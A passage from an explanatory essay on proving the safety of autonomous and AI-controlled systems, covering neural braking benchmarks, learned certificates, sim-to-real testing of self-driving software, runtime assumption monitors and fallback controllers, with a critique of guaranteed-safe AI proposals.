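At first the method could not prove any cell safe, not even for a car almost 60 metres away and barely moving. After each step, it rounded the car's possible positions up to whole cells, which are 60 centimetres long. A slow car moves a centimetre or two in a twentieth of a second, but the rounding let it move a whole cell, so after enough steps its possible positions reached the obstacle. Analysing three steps before rounding proved 2,669 cells safe. Simulations found crashes in another 3,463, and 3,868 remained undecided. The brake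 worked slightly worse when it acted ten times a second instead of twenty, but the undecided share fell from 38.7 to 7.4 per cent because there were fewer steps to round.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, settled every cell of the same benchmark. They worked forwards from each starting cell and backwards from the crash, and showed that the two sets of states did not overlap. They also built a better generator for the colour version and call it a world model, meaning a learned neural simulator. Its inputs include physical conditions such as lighting, so a proof over a range of inputs covers a known range of conditions.

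| Images and verifier | Proved safe | Crash found | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grey, Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour, Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The team had not yet analysed 1,822 of the undecided colour cells. No braking could prevent most of the crashes, because the benchmark's car can slow down by at most about 7.9 metres per second squared. Even full braking from the start would end in a crash from about 32 per cent of the starting states.

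This is an impressive result for a system with a camera, but the system is small, with two state variables, images of 32 by 32 pixels, and an obstacle that never moves. The colour result also uses a simpler perception network than the benchmark's original. With the original network, the method proved only 10 cells in about 10 GPU-hours, compared with 120 for the simpler one. However, the original network estimates distances more than twice as accurately.

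### Learned certificates

Another way to prove safety is to find a certificate, a function whose existence implies that the system is safe. Take a car that is braking at 8 metres per second squared towards a stationary obstacle, with speed $v$ and gap $d$, and define

$$B(d,v) = d - 2 - \frac{v^2}{16}.$$

If $B$ is not negative, the gap is at least 2 metres. As the car brakes, $d$ falls at the rate $v$, and $v^2/16$ falls at the same rate, so $B$ stays constant until the car stops. This shows, without simulating the journey, that a car is safe if it starts braking with $B$ at zero or above. At 20 metres per second, $B$ is zero or above when the gap is at least 27 metres.

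A certificate can also bound the probability of a crash. Suppose a function $V$ is never negative, is at least 1 in every crash, and never rises on average from one step to the next. The chance of a crash is then at most the value of $V$ at the start. If $V$ starts at 0.001, the chance is at most one in a thousand.

For complicated systems, nobody can write such a function by hand, but a neural network may be able to learn one. Training searches for a function that meets the conditions, a checker tests whether it meets them everywhere, and any counterexamples go back into training. The network doesn't have to be reliable as long as the checker is. Ammann calls these learned functions, known as neural certificates, a promising alternative when a conventional proof may be intractable, as it may be for a neural network that controls a power grid.

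Checking a certificate is easier than finding one because its conditions concern one step at a time. But for a brake with a camera, the checker must still show that the conditions hold for every image the model allows. A certificate therefore depends on the same description of the images as the cell-by-cell proofs do.

### Would faster theorem proving close the gap?

ARIA's bet on AI-written proofs has some support. Ammann's reading list includes 2025 research on AI systems that do formal mathematical reasoning at olympiad level. This is good evidence that AI systems can find difficult proofs once somebody has stated the theorem, but much weaker evidence about cars and power grids.

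In the braking benchmark, better proof search reduced the number of undecided cells from 3,868 to none with the same image generator. The improvement came from better algorithms and more computing time, not from an AI theorem prover, but AI might make further gains of the same kind. If it cut the computing time for the search a thousandfold, the complete proof would take about one GPU-hour.

That proof would still apply only to the generator's images. On a standard measure of structural similarity, where 1 is a perfect match, the grey generator scored only 0.449 against images it had not trained on. The new colour generator scored 0.823, but against images from a driving simulator, not a real camera. Akinwande and colleagues say that no formal guarantee connects their generator to the camera it replaces, and a faster prover would not provide one.

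Faster proof search could improve the models indirectly, because researchers simplify them partly to keep the proofs manageable. If they let the obstacle move and divided its speed into 100 ranges, there would be a million cells. With the same computing time per cell, the grey proof would take about 104,000 GPU-hours, or 12 years on one GPU. A prover a thousand times faster would reduce that to about four days. Researchers could then include the lead car's motion, but they would still need evidence from real roads about how hard lead cars brake.

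## Checking the model against the real world

Engineers can get evidence from real roads by staging a simulated situation with a real car or by looking for it in recordings of ordinary driving. Both methods measure the sim-to-real gap, the difference between how a system behaves in simulation and in the real world. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this gap can mislead engineers. A simulator that is easier to drive in than the real world hides real failures and creates false confidence, while one that produces failures of its own creates false alarms, so engineers waste time on faults the car doesn't have.

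### A hesitant pedestrian on a test track

For *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, researchers from two Californian universities, the motoring association AAA and the electronics firm LG ran the same Scenic scenario in a simulator and on a track at GoMentum Station, a test site in Concord, California, with 19 miles of road. They drove around part of the site collecting laser scans and tens of thousands of photographs, which they used to build a detailed copy for LG's driving simulator. Apollo 3.5, open-source self-driving software from Baidu, drove both the simulated car and the real one, a Lincoln with a laser scanner and three cameras.

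In the scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and then walks on. The Scenic program fixes the starting positions and sets the pedestrian's speed at 1 metre per second. It draws three numbers at random: how long the pedestrian waits before setting off (7 to 15 seconds), how far they walk before hesitating (4 to 7 metres) and how long they hesitate (1 to 3 seconds). The specification requires the centres of the car and the pedestrian to stay more than 2.5 metres apart. A violation in front of the car is at least a very near miss, because the front bumper is 2.1 metres from the car's centre. But the side is 0.95 metres from the centre, so a pedestrian beside the car can violate the specification while more than a metre away from it.

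VerifAI ran 1,294 simulations, and about 2 per cent broke the rule. Most failures formed one cluster, in which the pedestrian stopped after a short walk. Others occurred after long waits, but the track equipment couldn't easily reproduce those. The researchers chose seven cases for the track: two failures from the cluster, three "marginal" cases that passed but lay close to failures, and two safe cases surrounded by other passes.

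On the track, a motor pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road on a platform. The researchers wanted the dummy to start when the car came within a set distance, but the equipment didn't support this, so they instead started a timer when the car moved off and triggered the dummy by hand when the time was up. Eight people needed half a day to set up and another half a day for about 25 runs, of which the published results cover 23.

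| Test case | Closest distance in simulation | Closest distance on the track | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure 1 | 2.23 m | 2.06 to 6.19 m | 2 of 4 |
| Failure 2 | 1.91 m | 1.58 to 3.24 m | 3 of 4 |
| Marginal 1 | 4.05 m | 7.20 to 7.89 m | 0 of 2 |
| Marginal 2 | 4.78 m | 3.40 to 14.38 m | 0 of 5 |
| Marginal 3 | 5.85 m | 1.94 to 6.36 m | 1 of 3 |
| Safe 1 | 5.45 m | 2.79 to 8.50 m | 0 of 3 |
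| Safe 2 | 5.95 m | 6.36 to 9.00 m | 0 of 2 |

Five of the eight track runs of cases that had failed in simulation (62.5 per cent) were unsafe, and in one of them the car hit the dummy. Fourteen of the 15 track runs of cases that had passed in simulation (93.3 per cent) were safe. The other was a very near miss, although the simulated car had stayed almost 6 metres away.

The researchers replayed the recordings and attributed the collision to perception, because Apollo had failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In four other unsafe runs, Apollo kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and overtaking. In the sixth, it predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car.

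### How much 23 runs can support

The simulated results helped to predict what happened on the track. If they had been irrelevant, the chance that at least five of the six unsafe runs would come from the eight runs of cases that had failed in simulation would be about 0.9 per cent. But this calculation treats the runs as independent, and they are repeats of only seven cases. Both cases that failed in simulation had at least one unsafe run on the track, as did one of the five that passed. If we count cases instead of runs, chance alone would give an equally good match one time in seven.

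The percentages are also very rough. Even if the runs are independent, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the 62.5 per cent figure goes from about 24 to 91 per cent. The two safe cases had no unsafe runs in five attempts, but five safe runs in a row would happen 5 per cent of the time even if 45 per cent of such runs were unsafe.

The study gives better evidence for its claim that simulation can help engineers choose track tests. Seven cases picked at random from the program would have had only about a 13 per cent chance of including a simulated failure. Since about 25 track runs take a day, choosing tests by simulation saves a worthwhile amount of time.

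The one unsafe run among the simulated passes is worrying because when nearly everything passes in simulation, even a small share of false passes can account for most of the real danger. If the two percentages from the track held for every case the program can generate, about 7.8 per cent of real runs would be unsafe, four times the simulated rate, and five-sixths of those unsafe runs would come from cases that had passed in simulation. The true figure is probably lower, because the researchers chose three of their five passing cases from near the failures.

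### Comparing the trajectories

Some of the mismatch came from the hand-triggered dummy, which didn't move exactly when the program specified. To remove this timing error, the researchers read the actual timings from the track recordings and ran new simulations with them. They did this for four runs with accurate GPS data, running five identical simulations of each.

They compared the car's real and simulated trajectories using two measures. The Skorokhod metric measures the worst deviation in position or timing, so two trajectories are at distance 1 if they differ by 1 metre at a single point, or if they are identical except that one is a second late. Dynamic time warping averages deviations over the whole trajectory, so a deviation at one point barely affects it. The real trajectories were between 5.1 and 10.9 from their simulations on the Skorokhod metric, while repeated simulations were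 between 1.1 and 3.7 from each other. With dynamic time warping, the real trajectories were 0.9 to 1.4 from their simulations, and repeated simulations were about 0.2 to 0.4 from each other. The real and simulated cars therefore took broadly similar paths, but the differences were large where they deviated most.

A guarantee has to hold even at the worst moment. If an engineer can show that every real trajectory stays within a known Skorokhod distance of a simulated one, she can carry a proof over from simulation to reality by adding a margin. For the automatic brake, if the real gap never differs from the simulated gap by more than 1 metre, a proof that the simulated gap stays above 3 metres shows that the real gap stays above 2. In the track study, the two safe cases had simulated margins of about 3 metres, but even the smallest measured deviation was about 5 metres or seconds. Four runs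 also couldn't establish a limit for all runs. The researchers concluded that their simulator was not yet accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car from simulation alone.

They found several possible causes. Apollo would not start from the real car's position in the simulator, so they had to move the simulated car slightly. The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator didn't correctly model a slight uphill slope. The simulated laser scanner returned fewer points, the camera images were synthetic, and Apollo ran on different computers, which could change its timing.

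The five repeat simulations differed even though the simulator was deterministic, so Apollo or its connection to the simulator must have introduced the variation. Part of the gap therefore came from $S$, the system under test, and a better model of the road would not have removed that part. The researchers suggest that cases with consistent results across simulations are more likely to recur on the track, while large variation may indicate a fault in the driving software.

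### Looking for simulated failures in real data

Since 25 runs take eight people a day, a developer can restage only a few failures. *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (Kim, Shenoy and colleagues, 2021) proposed searching recordings of real driving instead. If a neural network misses a car in a simulated scene, the developer finds real images that match the scene's Scenic program and checks whether the network misses cars in those too.

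The search uses labels, which list the objects in each image with their positions, headings and types. A label matches a program if each object in the program can be paired with a different object in the label so that the program gives the recorded values a probability (or probability density) above zero. The search ignores extra objects in the image and any feature that appears only in the program or only in the label.

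Take a program that puts another car 4 to 10 metres ahead of the car with the camera, and outside a junction. The algorithm works as follows:

1. It sorts the features so that each comes after the ones it depends on. Here the order is the camera car's position, its heading, the other car's position and the other car's heading.
2. It picks a way to pair the program's objects with those in the label.
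3. It turns the first feature into a formula and asks an SMT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of constraints, whether the recorded value is possible. For the camera car's position, this means checking that the point is on a road.
4. If the value is possible, the algorithm inserts it into the program as a fixed number and goes on to the next feature. If not, it rejects this pairing and any other that contains the same mistake, and returns to step 2.
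5. Once every feature has passed, it checks the `require` statements, such as the one that keeps the other car out of junctions. If they hold, the image matches.

Some features must share a formula. If a program places two cars relative to the same spot on the kerb, and the label doesn't record that spot, the solver has to find a spot that fits both cars. A single formula for the whole program would also be correct, but it would quickly get too large to solve. Kim and colleagues prove that their algorithm finds exactly the matching labels as long as the solver returns correct results.

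They tested it on 700 images of Boston from nuScenes, a public driving dataset. Three people searched the same images, and the researchers counted only the matches all three agreed on.

| Scenario | Matches found by all three people | Matches found by the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian in a junction | 42 | 58 |
| Two vehicles crossing a junction | 5 | 7 |
| The camera car driving against traffic near another vehicle | 0 | 2 |
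| Four vehicles on a two-lane road | 2 | 2 |
| A car cutting in from the right | 0 | 0 |

The algorithm found every image that the people had agreed on. It also found 12 correct matches that they had missed and eight incorrect ones, all in the first scenario. The errors came from the labels, which put some pedestrians in a junction when the image showed them on the pavement beside it.

A person took about an hour to do all five searches. The algorithm took 7 to 40 minutes for each, which was longer in total but required no human attention. At that speed, one search through a million images would take one to six weeks on the same equipment. The search time also grows exponentially with the number of objects, because the algorithm may have to try every pairing.

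Kim and colleagues tested the search but did not run a neural network on the matching images, so their results don't show how often simulated failures recur in real data. Rare scenes would also provide little evidence. If a network passed on all 50 correct matches for the pedestrian scenario, and the images were independent, the developer could say with 95 per cent confidence that it fails on less than about 6 per cent of such scenes. With the two images of driving against traffic, the limit would be 78 per cent. The empty result for the last scenario is still useful, because developers can use it to decide which scenes to record.

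The search can also leave out the detail that caused a failure. In the early VerifAI test, a network missed traffic cones when the broken-down car behind them was orange. The nuScenes labels don't include colour, so a search for that scene would return cars of any colour. If the network then passed on those scenes, the developer might wrongly conclude that the simulated failure was a false alarm. The method also handles only single moments, so it can't search for a lead car that brakes suddenly.

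### What a mismatch does to a guarantee

Even when a model includes the right situations, it may give them the wrong frequencies. Let $F$ be the set of situations in which the automatic brake fails. If no situation is more than $r$ times as frequent in reality as in the model, then

$$P_{\text{real}}(F) = \sum_{s \in F} P_{\text{real}}(s) \le \sum_{s \in F} r\,P_{\text{model}}(s) = r\,P_{\text{model}}(F).$$

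The real failure rate is therefore at most $r$ times the modelled one. Suppose 3,000 clean runs have given the engineer a bound of 0.1 per cent. If $r$ is 5, her bound for the real road is 0.5 per cent.

In the braking program without its one-second rule, the brake fails on about 8 per cent of runs. Suppose, again with invented figures, that half of all real gaps are between 10 and 15 metres, where the program puts a sixth of them, and half of all real speeds are between 25 and 30 metres per second, where the program puts a quarter. If gaps and speeds are independent and evenly spread within each range, $r$ is 3 times 2, or 6, so the bound is about 49 per cent. The actual failure rate would be about 32 per cent. The bound is too high because it applies the worst ratio to every failure, but it is closer to the actual rate than the program's 8 per cent.

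Finding a value for $r$ is difficult because $r$ depends on the situation whose probability the model underestimates most, which may be rare. If the model gives an event a probability of one in a million, and the event never occurs in 100,000 recorded trips, its real frequency could still be about 3 in 100,000, which is 30 times as high. Small errors also multiply. If a model has ten independent variables, and each has some value that is 1.5 times as common in reality as in the model, $r$ is about 58.

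If the real world contains situations that the model gives probability zero, no value of $r$ is large enough to give a bound. The original braking program has this problem, because its one-second rule excludes every failure, yet some real drivers follow less than one second behind. To get a bound, the engineer has to find an upper limit on how often such situations occur and add it to her figure. If they make up at most 0.2 per cent of real encounters, her 0.5 per cent becomes 0.7 per cent.

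The ratio also can't correct for a situation that ends differently in simulation and in reality, like the near miss in the third marginal case on the track, so the engineer has to add the probability of such false passes too. If that probability were anywhere near the one in 15 seen on the track, it would be far larger than the other two terms, and the guarantee would be useless even if the traffic statistics were exactly right.

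### What guaranteed-safe AI asks for

Dalrymple and colleagues' definition of a guaranteed-safe AI system (Definition 3.1) doesn't require comparing the world model with observations. Its closest requirement is that the world model cover all relevant effects. The formal definition in their appendix omits that requirement too, so a world model in which the following car always stops instantly would satisfy it.

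The Level 2 test, which checks whether a learner gives "sufficient credence" to human-made models, doesn't fill this gap. The paper doesn't define "sufficient", and the test compares models only with other models, so a learner can pass it and still be wrong about the road. For example, a learner could give full credence to the standard formula for stopping distance but set the car's braking at 8 metres per second squared on every road. If a wet road allows only 4, the car needs 50 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, not 25. Measuring a few stops on a wet road would reveal the error. If the accepted model is wrong, the test could also count against a learner that had found a better one.

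Dalrymple and colleagues write that ensuring predictive accuracy would probably be one of the main challenges for world models written by language models. They don't say how accurate a model must be or what data to test it on. In a footnote, they add that a model need not predict everything or be precise, and that a more abstract model may be easier to verify but less accurate.

The footnote is right that precision isn't always needed, as the first model of the lead driver shows. Checking that model's braking limit of 8 metres per second squared means looking for a lead car that brakes harder. One reliable recording of 9 metres per second squared would refute the limit, while hundreds of recordings of gentle braking would barely support it. A model with probabilities needs a different check, such as comparing its frequencies with recorded ones. The paper recommends looking for signs of an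 inaccurate model during operation, but it doesn't set out either check, or any other protocol for comparing a world model with the world before the system goes into use.

Some of this is understandable in a paper that defines a family of approaches, since a test for a car would not suit a medical adviser. But the omission is odd given the paper's sources. Seshia co-wrote the 2020 track study, the 2021 search method and the 2024 paper. The 2024 paper also appears to cite the track study as an example of engineers building an adequate world model by hand, although Seshia and his co-authors had written in that study that their simulator couldn't support guarantees about the real car.

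### What researchers can now measure

From 4,195 publications, Lambertenghi and colleagues selected 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality in driving tests. About 76 per cent try to reduce the gap, and 94 per cent report some kind of measurement or validation. But only 61 studies use more than one of four kinds of measurement: how closely the simulated sensor data match real data, how the driving system behaves, how the vehicle moves, and whether the outcome is safe. A study that measures only how realistic the images are can't show whether more realistic images change the result of a crash test.

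They also warn that using real data in a simulator doesn't show that the simulator is right. The copy of GoMentum came from laser scans and photographs of the site, but the simulated car still took the turn too sharply. To make such differences easier to trace, they divide a test into six components and record which are real and which are simulated. The components are the road and weather, the other road users, the sensors, the estimate of the car's position, the vehicle's motion, and the driving software with its computer.

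*Industrial-Grade Sensor Simulation via Gaussian Splatting* (2025) tests the rendered images in a driving simulation separately from its other components. Gaussian splatting rebuilds a three-dimensional scene from recorded images and renders it from new viewpoints. The researchers took 50 recorded clips in which a car followed another or another car cut in, reran the same driving software in simulation, and measured how far the simulated car drifted from the real car's path. In one version, the software worked from rendered images. In the other, it instead received the objects that the real car had detected. The drift was similar in both, so the rendered images added little error on average. However, both versions used the same simulated traffic and vehicle motion, so the comparison doesn't test whether those were accurate. An average over 50 clips could also hide a large error in one of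 them.

*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 163 works and concluded that a learned world model's predictive accuracy alone can't establish safety. It describes an experiment by Lambert and others with a learned model of a cart that balances a pole. After an optimiser changed part of the model, the model fitted the validation data as well as before, but a controller relying on it performed much worse.

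Wang and colleagues therefore recommend testing whether an error changes a decision. A tester would compare the model's predictions for a fixed set of possible actions, all starting from the same situation, with the results in an independent simulator or a controlled physical test. They don't present this as an established method.

The braking example shows why it could help. Both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second with a gap of 20 metres, and the following car can brake 0.5, 0.8 or 1 second after the lead car. The smallest gaps are 10, 4 and 0 metres. Suppose one learned model predicts 12, 6 and 2.5 metres, and another predicts 17, 4 and 0. The first has the smaller average error, about 2.2 metres against 2.3. But it wrongly predicts that braking after 1 second keeps the gap above 2 metres, while the second correctly predicts which actions are safe.

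Recordings of ordinary driving can't fully replace such a test. They show what happened after the action the car took, but a world model must also predict what would have happened if the car had acted differently. Wang and colleagues consider this kind of testing especially underdeveloped when it covers long periods. Some actions may be too dangerous to try with a real car, and trying them in a second simulator requires evidence that it is accurate.

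## Monitoring the model's assumptions during operation

A model of the road can pass every test before a car goes on sale and still become wrong later, because tyres wear and drivers change their habits. An assumption monitor checks during operation whether the assumptions behind a guarantee still hold. If an assumption fails, the system can switch to a fallback, such as slowing down or handing control to a person.

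A monitor has only its sensors' readings up to the present. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, therefore gives it three possible outputs: the property holds, the property fails, or the readings so far are inconclusive. Some errors don't affect the readings, so no monitor can detect them. Bollig also describes a system in which every error eventually produces a visible signal, but with no limit on the delay. A monitor for that system will detect every error, but it is useless for an automatic brake because the detection could come too late.

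### Deriving assumptions from the system

Seshia (2019), in *Introspective Environment Modeling*, proposes starting with the system and asking in which environments it would be safe, whereas engineers usually start by writing down what they know about the environment. The aim is to find the weakest assumption that guarantees safety, meaning the one that rules out the fewest environments. Assuming that there are no other cars, for example, would make almost any brake safe, but that assumption is too strong to hold on ordinary roads.

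Let $x_S$ be the state of the system, $y$ its sensor readings and $z$ its commands to the brakes and steering. The state of the environment is unknown, and so is the list of objects in it. The requirement that really matters, $\Phi^*$, depends on that unknown state, so no monitor can check it directly. The engineer replaces it with a requirement $\Phi$ about $x_S$, $y$ and $z$. She also needs a sensor model $\Sigma$, which describes the sequences of readings that the sensors can physically produce, and she has to show that any system satisfying $\Phi$ also satisfies $\Phi^*$ in every environment consistent with $\Sigma$. The problem is then to find an assumption $\Psi(x_S, y, z)$ such that the system satisfies

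$$\Psi \Rightarrow \Phi$$

in all those environments.

Seshia adds two conditions. The monitor must check $\Psi$ efficiently, ideally using time and memory that don't grow as the system runs. $\Psi$ must also fail well before $\Phi$ does, so that the system has time to act. Once $\Psi$ fails, the system no longer has to satisfy $\Phi$, but it should still meet a smaller set of core safety requirements.

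This is a promising way to handle variables that nobody has named, because $\Psi$ refers only to quantities the system can measure. If a radar measures the distance to the nearest solid object, the assumption "nothing solid is within stopping distance" covers a fallen mattress even if no engineer thought of one.

However, much of the difficulty moves into the sensor model. Seshia expects sensors to be easier to model than environments because there are far fewer kinds of sensor. That is plausible for a radar, but for a camera the engineer would still have to describe which roads produce which images, the work she hoped to avoid.

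### Five cars in the slow lane

The paper's first example is an autonomous car travelling at 20 metres per second past five slower cars, A to E, in the lane on its right. Any of them might pull out. The autonomous car can stop within 40 metres, and its laser scanner, which the paper assumes is perfect, has a range of 300 metres. No monitor can check that the car will never hit anything, so the requirement becomes that, during the 2 seconds the paper allows for stopping, the car hits nothing its sensors can detect.

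Working backwards from this requirement gives the short assumption that A moves sideways at less than 1 metre per second and B at less than 0.5. The other three cars are beyond the braking distance, so the assumption doesn't restrict how they move. The autonomous car checks the two speeds every few milliseconds and switches to a more cautious mode if either is too high.

A car that brakes steadily from 20 metres per second and stops in 40 metres takes 4 seconds, not the 2 seconds given in the example. With vehicles 2 metres wide in the middle of 3-metre lanes, B has to cross about 1 metre to cause a collision, so its limit of 0.5 metres per second appears to rest on the 2-second figure. With 4 seconds, the limit would be 0.25 metres per second. Seshia calls this kind of manual reasoning tedious even for a small example, and wants algorithms to do it.

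### Finding assumptions automatically

The paper describes such an algorithm for a simplified case, based on work that Seshia published with Li, Sadigh and Sastry in 2014. The engineer divides the road into squares and writes the requirements in linear temporal logic, which can express ideas such as "always" and "at the next step". The algorithm treats driving as a game against an environment that tries to make the system fail:

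1. It checks whether any controller can meet the requirements whatever the environment does. If so, the system needs no assumption.
2. If not, it works out how the environment can force a failure, and represents all the ways of doing so as a graph.
3. It looks for a set of edges that cuts every path from the start to a failure. Cutting an edge means assuming that the environment will not make that move.
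4. Each edge has a cost, which reflects how undesirable it is to raise an alarm there. The algorithm picks the cheapest cut that lies at least $T$ steps before any failure, so that an alarm gives $T$ steps of warning.

Each part of the resulting assumption rules out one situation immediately following another, so the monitor only has to compare two consecutive steps.

In the paper's example, car A must keep car B in view, but car C can get between them and block both the view and the road. With $T = 1$, the algorithm produces an assumption that rules out three combinations of moves by B and C from one starting position. If one of these occurs, A's human driver gets one step of warning before A may lose sight of B. The assumption might fail often in real traffic because these moves are ordinary driving, so it makes more sense as a rule for when to hand over control than as a prediction of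 what B and C will do.

Seshia admits that this method is hard to scale because it lists every state explicitly. It also works only where dividing the road into squares makes sense, and its sensor model is highly simplified. Two years later, Seshia and colleagues still described progress on introspective modelling as "very preliminary steps".

### A correct alarm that comes too late

The braking example shows why the warning time matters. Suppose that both cars travel at 20 metres per second, and that the following car reacts after half a second and can brake at only 6 metres per second squared. All these figures are invented, and only contact between the cars counts as a failure. If the lead car brakes at up to $a$ metres per second squared, the gap in metres must be at least

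$$0.5 \times 20 + \frac{20^2}{2 \times 6} - \frac{20^2}{2a}.$$

If the lead car never brakes harder than 6 metres per second squared, a gap of 10 metres is enough. If it brakes at 8 metres per second squared, the following car needs a gap of about 18.3 metres.

An engineer who assumes a limit of 6 can therefore prove that a 12-metre gap is safe. She adds a monitor that measures the lead car's deceleration and raises an alarm if it exceeds 6. If the lead car brakes at 8, the following car must start braking within 0.18 seconds to avoid a crash, but it takes half a second to react even if the monitor detects the violation instantly. It hits the lead car about 2.4 seconds after the lead car starts braking, while travelling at about 32 km/h. The monitor checked the right assumption and raised a correct alarm, but too late to prevent the crash.

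A monitor that measures the gap and the speeds can act earlier. If the following car travels at $v_f$ and the lead car at $v_l$, it can require a gap of at least

$$0.5\,v_f + \frac{v_f^2}{12} - \frac{v_l^2}{16},$$

which allows for a lead car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared. A 12-metre gap at 20 metres per second fails this test before anyone has braked. If the lead car keeps its speed, the following car can then restore the margin in about a second and a half by slowing at just 1 metre per second squared.

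This monitor still depends on the lead car never decelerating harder than 8. If the lead car hits a stationary lorry and stops within 5 metres, the following car needs a gap of 38.3 metres, and measurements of the current gap and speeds cannot show that such a collision is about to happen. The engineer has to justify the limit of 8 another way, for example from the grip of tyres.

### Checking the model used in the proof

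If engineers write a monitor separately from the environment model, the two may not match. In *Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification*, Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018) avoid this by generating both from the same description. They tried it on a cruise control program with four inputs: whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the car has reached the speed limit, whether the driver is braking and whether the driver is accelerating.

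When the model allowed every combination of inputs, a verifier needed 949 states and about 20 minutes to prove that the car brakes when conditions are unsafe, unless they become safe again. The researchers then assumed that drivers accelerate only when it is safe and never press both pedals at once. With these assumptions, the proof needed 355 states and less than 5 minutes.

Ferrando and colleagues changed the program so that the car always obeyed its driver, to see what happens when an assumption fails. The changed program passed verification only because of the model's assumption that drivers don't accelerate in unsafe conditions. In a motorway simulator, a driver who did so could cause a crash. The monitor logged the broken assumption at the moment of the unsafe acceleration. This is very useful during testing, because engineers can see which assumption to revise. For use after release,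 Ferrando and colleagues recommend handing control to a person or a failsafe system, but an alarm that starts with the dangerous action may leave too little time for either to take over.

A similar approach can sometimes detect things that nobody put in the model. DeVries, Fredericks and Cheng's *Analysis and Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems via Environmental Domain Knowledge & Modeling* presents Aether, a method that models the environment as a second system and checks at run time whether sensor readings match any situation in that model. The paper's example is a baby monitor with a scale and a motion sensor. It sounds an alarm if the weight in the crib is below 1 pound or nothing has moved for 3 seconds.

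Suppose a cat climbs into the crib and smothers the child. The scale reads 18 pounds and the cat keeps moving, so the device stays silent. But the environment model gives a child's weight as between 1 and 15 pounds, so the readings match no known situation and Aether can raise an alarm. Aether would not detect every cat, because a 7-pound baby and a 7-pound cat together weigh 14 pounds, which is within the range. DeVries and colleagues acknowledge that the sensors may also show no difference if the child climbs out just as a cat climbs in.

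### Acting safely under several models

An engineer who isn't sure which model is right can keep several. In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, Fulton and Platzer (2019) start with a set of candidate models, each with a controller that they have proved safe under that model. The system takes only actions that are safe under every remaining candidate. Among these safe actions, it can choose ones that help tell the candidates apart. After each action, it drops any candidates that are inconsistent with the outcome, which usually gives it more actions to choose from.

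In the braking example, one candidate might limit the lead car's braking to 6 metres per second squared and another to 8. Gentle braking by the lead car is consistent with both, so the following car would keep at least 18.3 metres back, which is enough for either limit. If the lead car then braked at 7, this would rule out the first candidate, but the following car would already have enough room.

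Fulton and Platzer tested the method on a simulated adaptive cruise control whose acceleration was multiplied by an unknown factor. The system had to identify this factor while driving. Over 1,000 training episodes, it had no safety violations and avoided 204 more crashes than one of their earlier methods.

Their theorem guarantees safety if at least one candidate is accurate. This condition is much weaker than requiring a single model to be right, but it can still fail. If the road is icy and no candidate includes ice, the observations may contradict all of them. The basic published algorithm would then permit every action, because it permits any action that is safe under all remaining models, and none remain. The theorem excludes this case by assumption. An engineer using the method on a real car should add a rule that triggers the fallback when no models remain.

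### Learned monitors and fallback controllers

Writing a monitor for a neural network is harder, because its designers often don't know when it will fail. Seshia and colleagues used VerifAI to learn a monitor for TaxiNet, Boeing's experimental taxiing system, from 500 simulated runs. They labelled each moment by whether the aircraft would stay close enough to the centreline over a period starting five steps later, so that an alarm would leave time for something else to take over. They then trained a decision tree to predict these labels.

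The first tree used only the weather, the time of day and the aircraft's starting position. It raised most of its alarms on clear afternoons, when the aircraft's shadow caused the network to make errors. But in many simulations the aircraft still left the runway near the 1,000-foot markers, where skid marks covered the centreline. The researchers added skid marks to the tree's inputs, and the new monitor switched to a safe controller after ten steps over them. That controller steered the aircraft back to the centre, and TaxiNet took over again once the skid marks ended.

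The learning algorithm could not discover skid marks by itself, because it could use only the variables the researchers gave it. The tutorial also advises against relying on the camera images or the network's output, since these are what the monitor is supposed to check. A real aircraft would therefore need some other way to locate skid marks, such as a map of the runway.

This arrangement of two controllers and a switch is called the Simplex architecture. A high-performance controller normally runs the system, and a simpler, verified one takes over when the monitor raises an alarm. In the TaxiNet experiment, the fallback was only a mock controller that imitated a human pilot. Seshia and colleagues suggest that a real one could ask for human help or stop the aircraft, though stopping would not be a good fallback in the air.

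The researchers tuned the monitor to raise more false alarms so that it would miss fewer dangerous situations. But they warn that people start to ignore a monitor that raises too many false alarms. Suppose 1 minute in 10,000 is dangerous, and a monitor detects every dangerous minute but also raises an alarm in 1 per cent of the safe ones. About 100 of every 101 alarms are then false.

### Monitors in guaranteed-safe AI

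Dalrymple and colleagues ask that the world model, or its relevant parts, be auditable or monitorable at run time. In their self-driving example, the monitors should act predictively, so that a backup system takes over before anything goes wrong. For AI systems in general, they suggest disabling the system if there are signs that its world model is inaccurate. They also call for a trustworthy backup, since the controller of a moving car can't be safely switched off. But their definition of guaranteed-safe AI doesn't require monitoring.

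Ammann's 2026 thesis for ARIA lists run-time monitoring among the tools that would help people oversee AI. The monitor would check whether new observations are consistent with the mathematical model of the environment, and alert people to anomalies that may affect safety. The thesis also describes some physical systems for which engineers would certify the combined behaviour of a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller.

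Certifying the combination is a good idea, because the proof then has to cover the switch from one controller to the other, including the time it takes. In the braking example, where the lead car may brake at 8 metres per second squared, the proof would fail for the monitor that measures deceleration but could succeed for the one that measures the gap, as long as the car starts with enough room and nobody cuts in.

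Neither document gives a general method for choosing which assumptions to monitor, which sensors to use or what the fallback should do. An engineer can work these out for the automatic brake. For a medical adviser, the first sign that the model is wrong may be a blood test weeks after the patient took the drug. A climate agent would have plenty of measurements, but it is hard to say what its backup controller would be.

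It is also unclear what "consistent with the model" should mean when the model uses probabilities, because a single event is then weak evidence. Suppose a model says that lead cars brake hard in 1 per cent of encounters, and the true figure is 2 per cent. A monitor would need roughly 800 encounters to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the error, even with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. During those encounters, the car would be operating under a guarantee that may already be invalid.

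### Actions that cannot be undone

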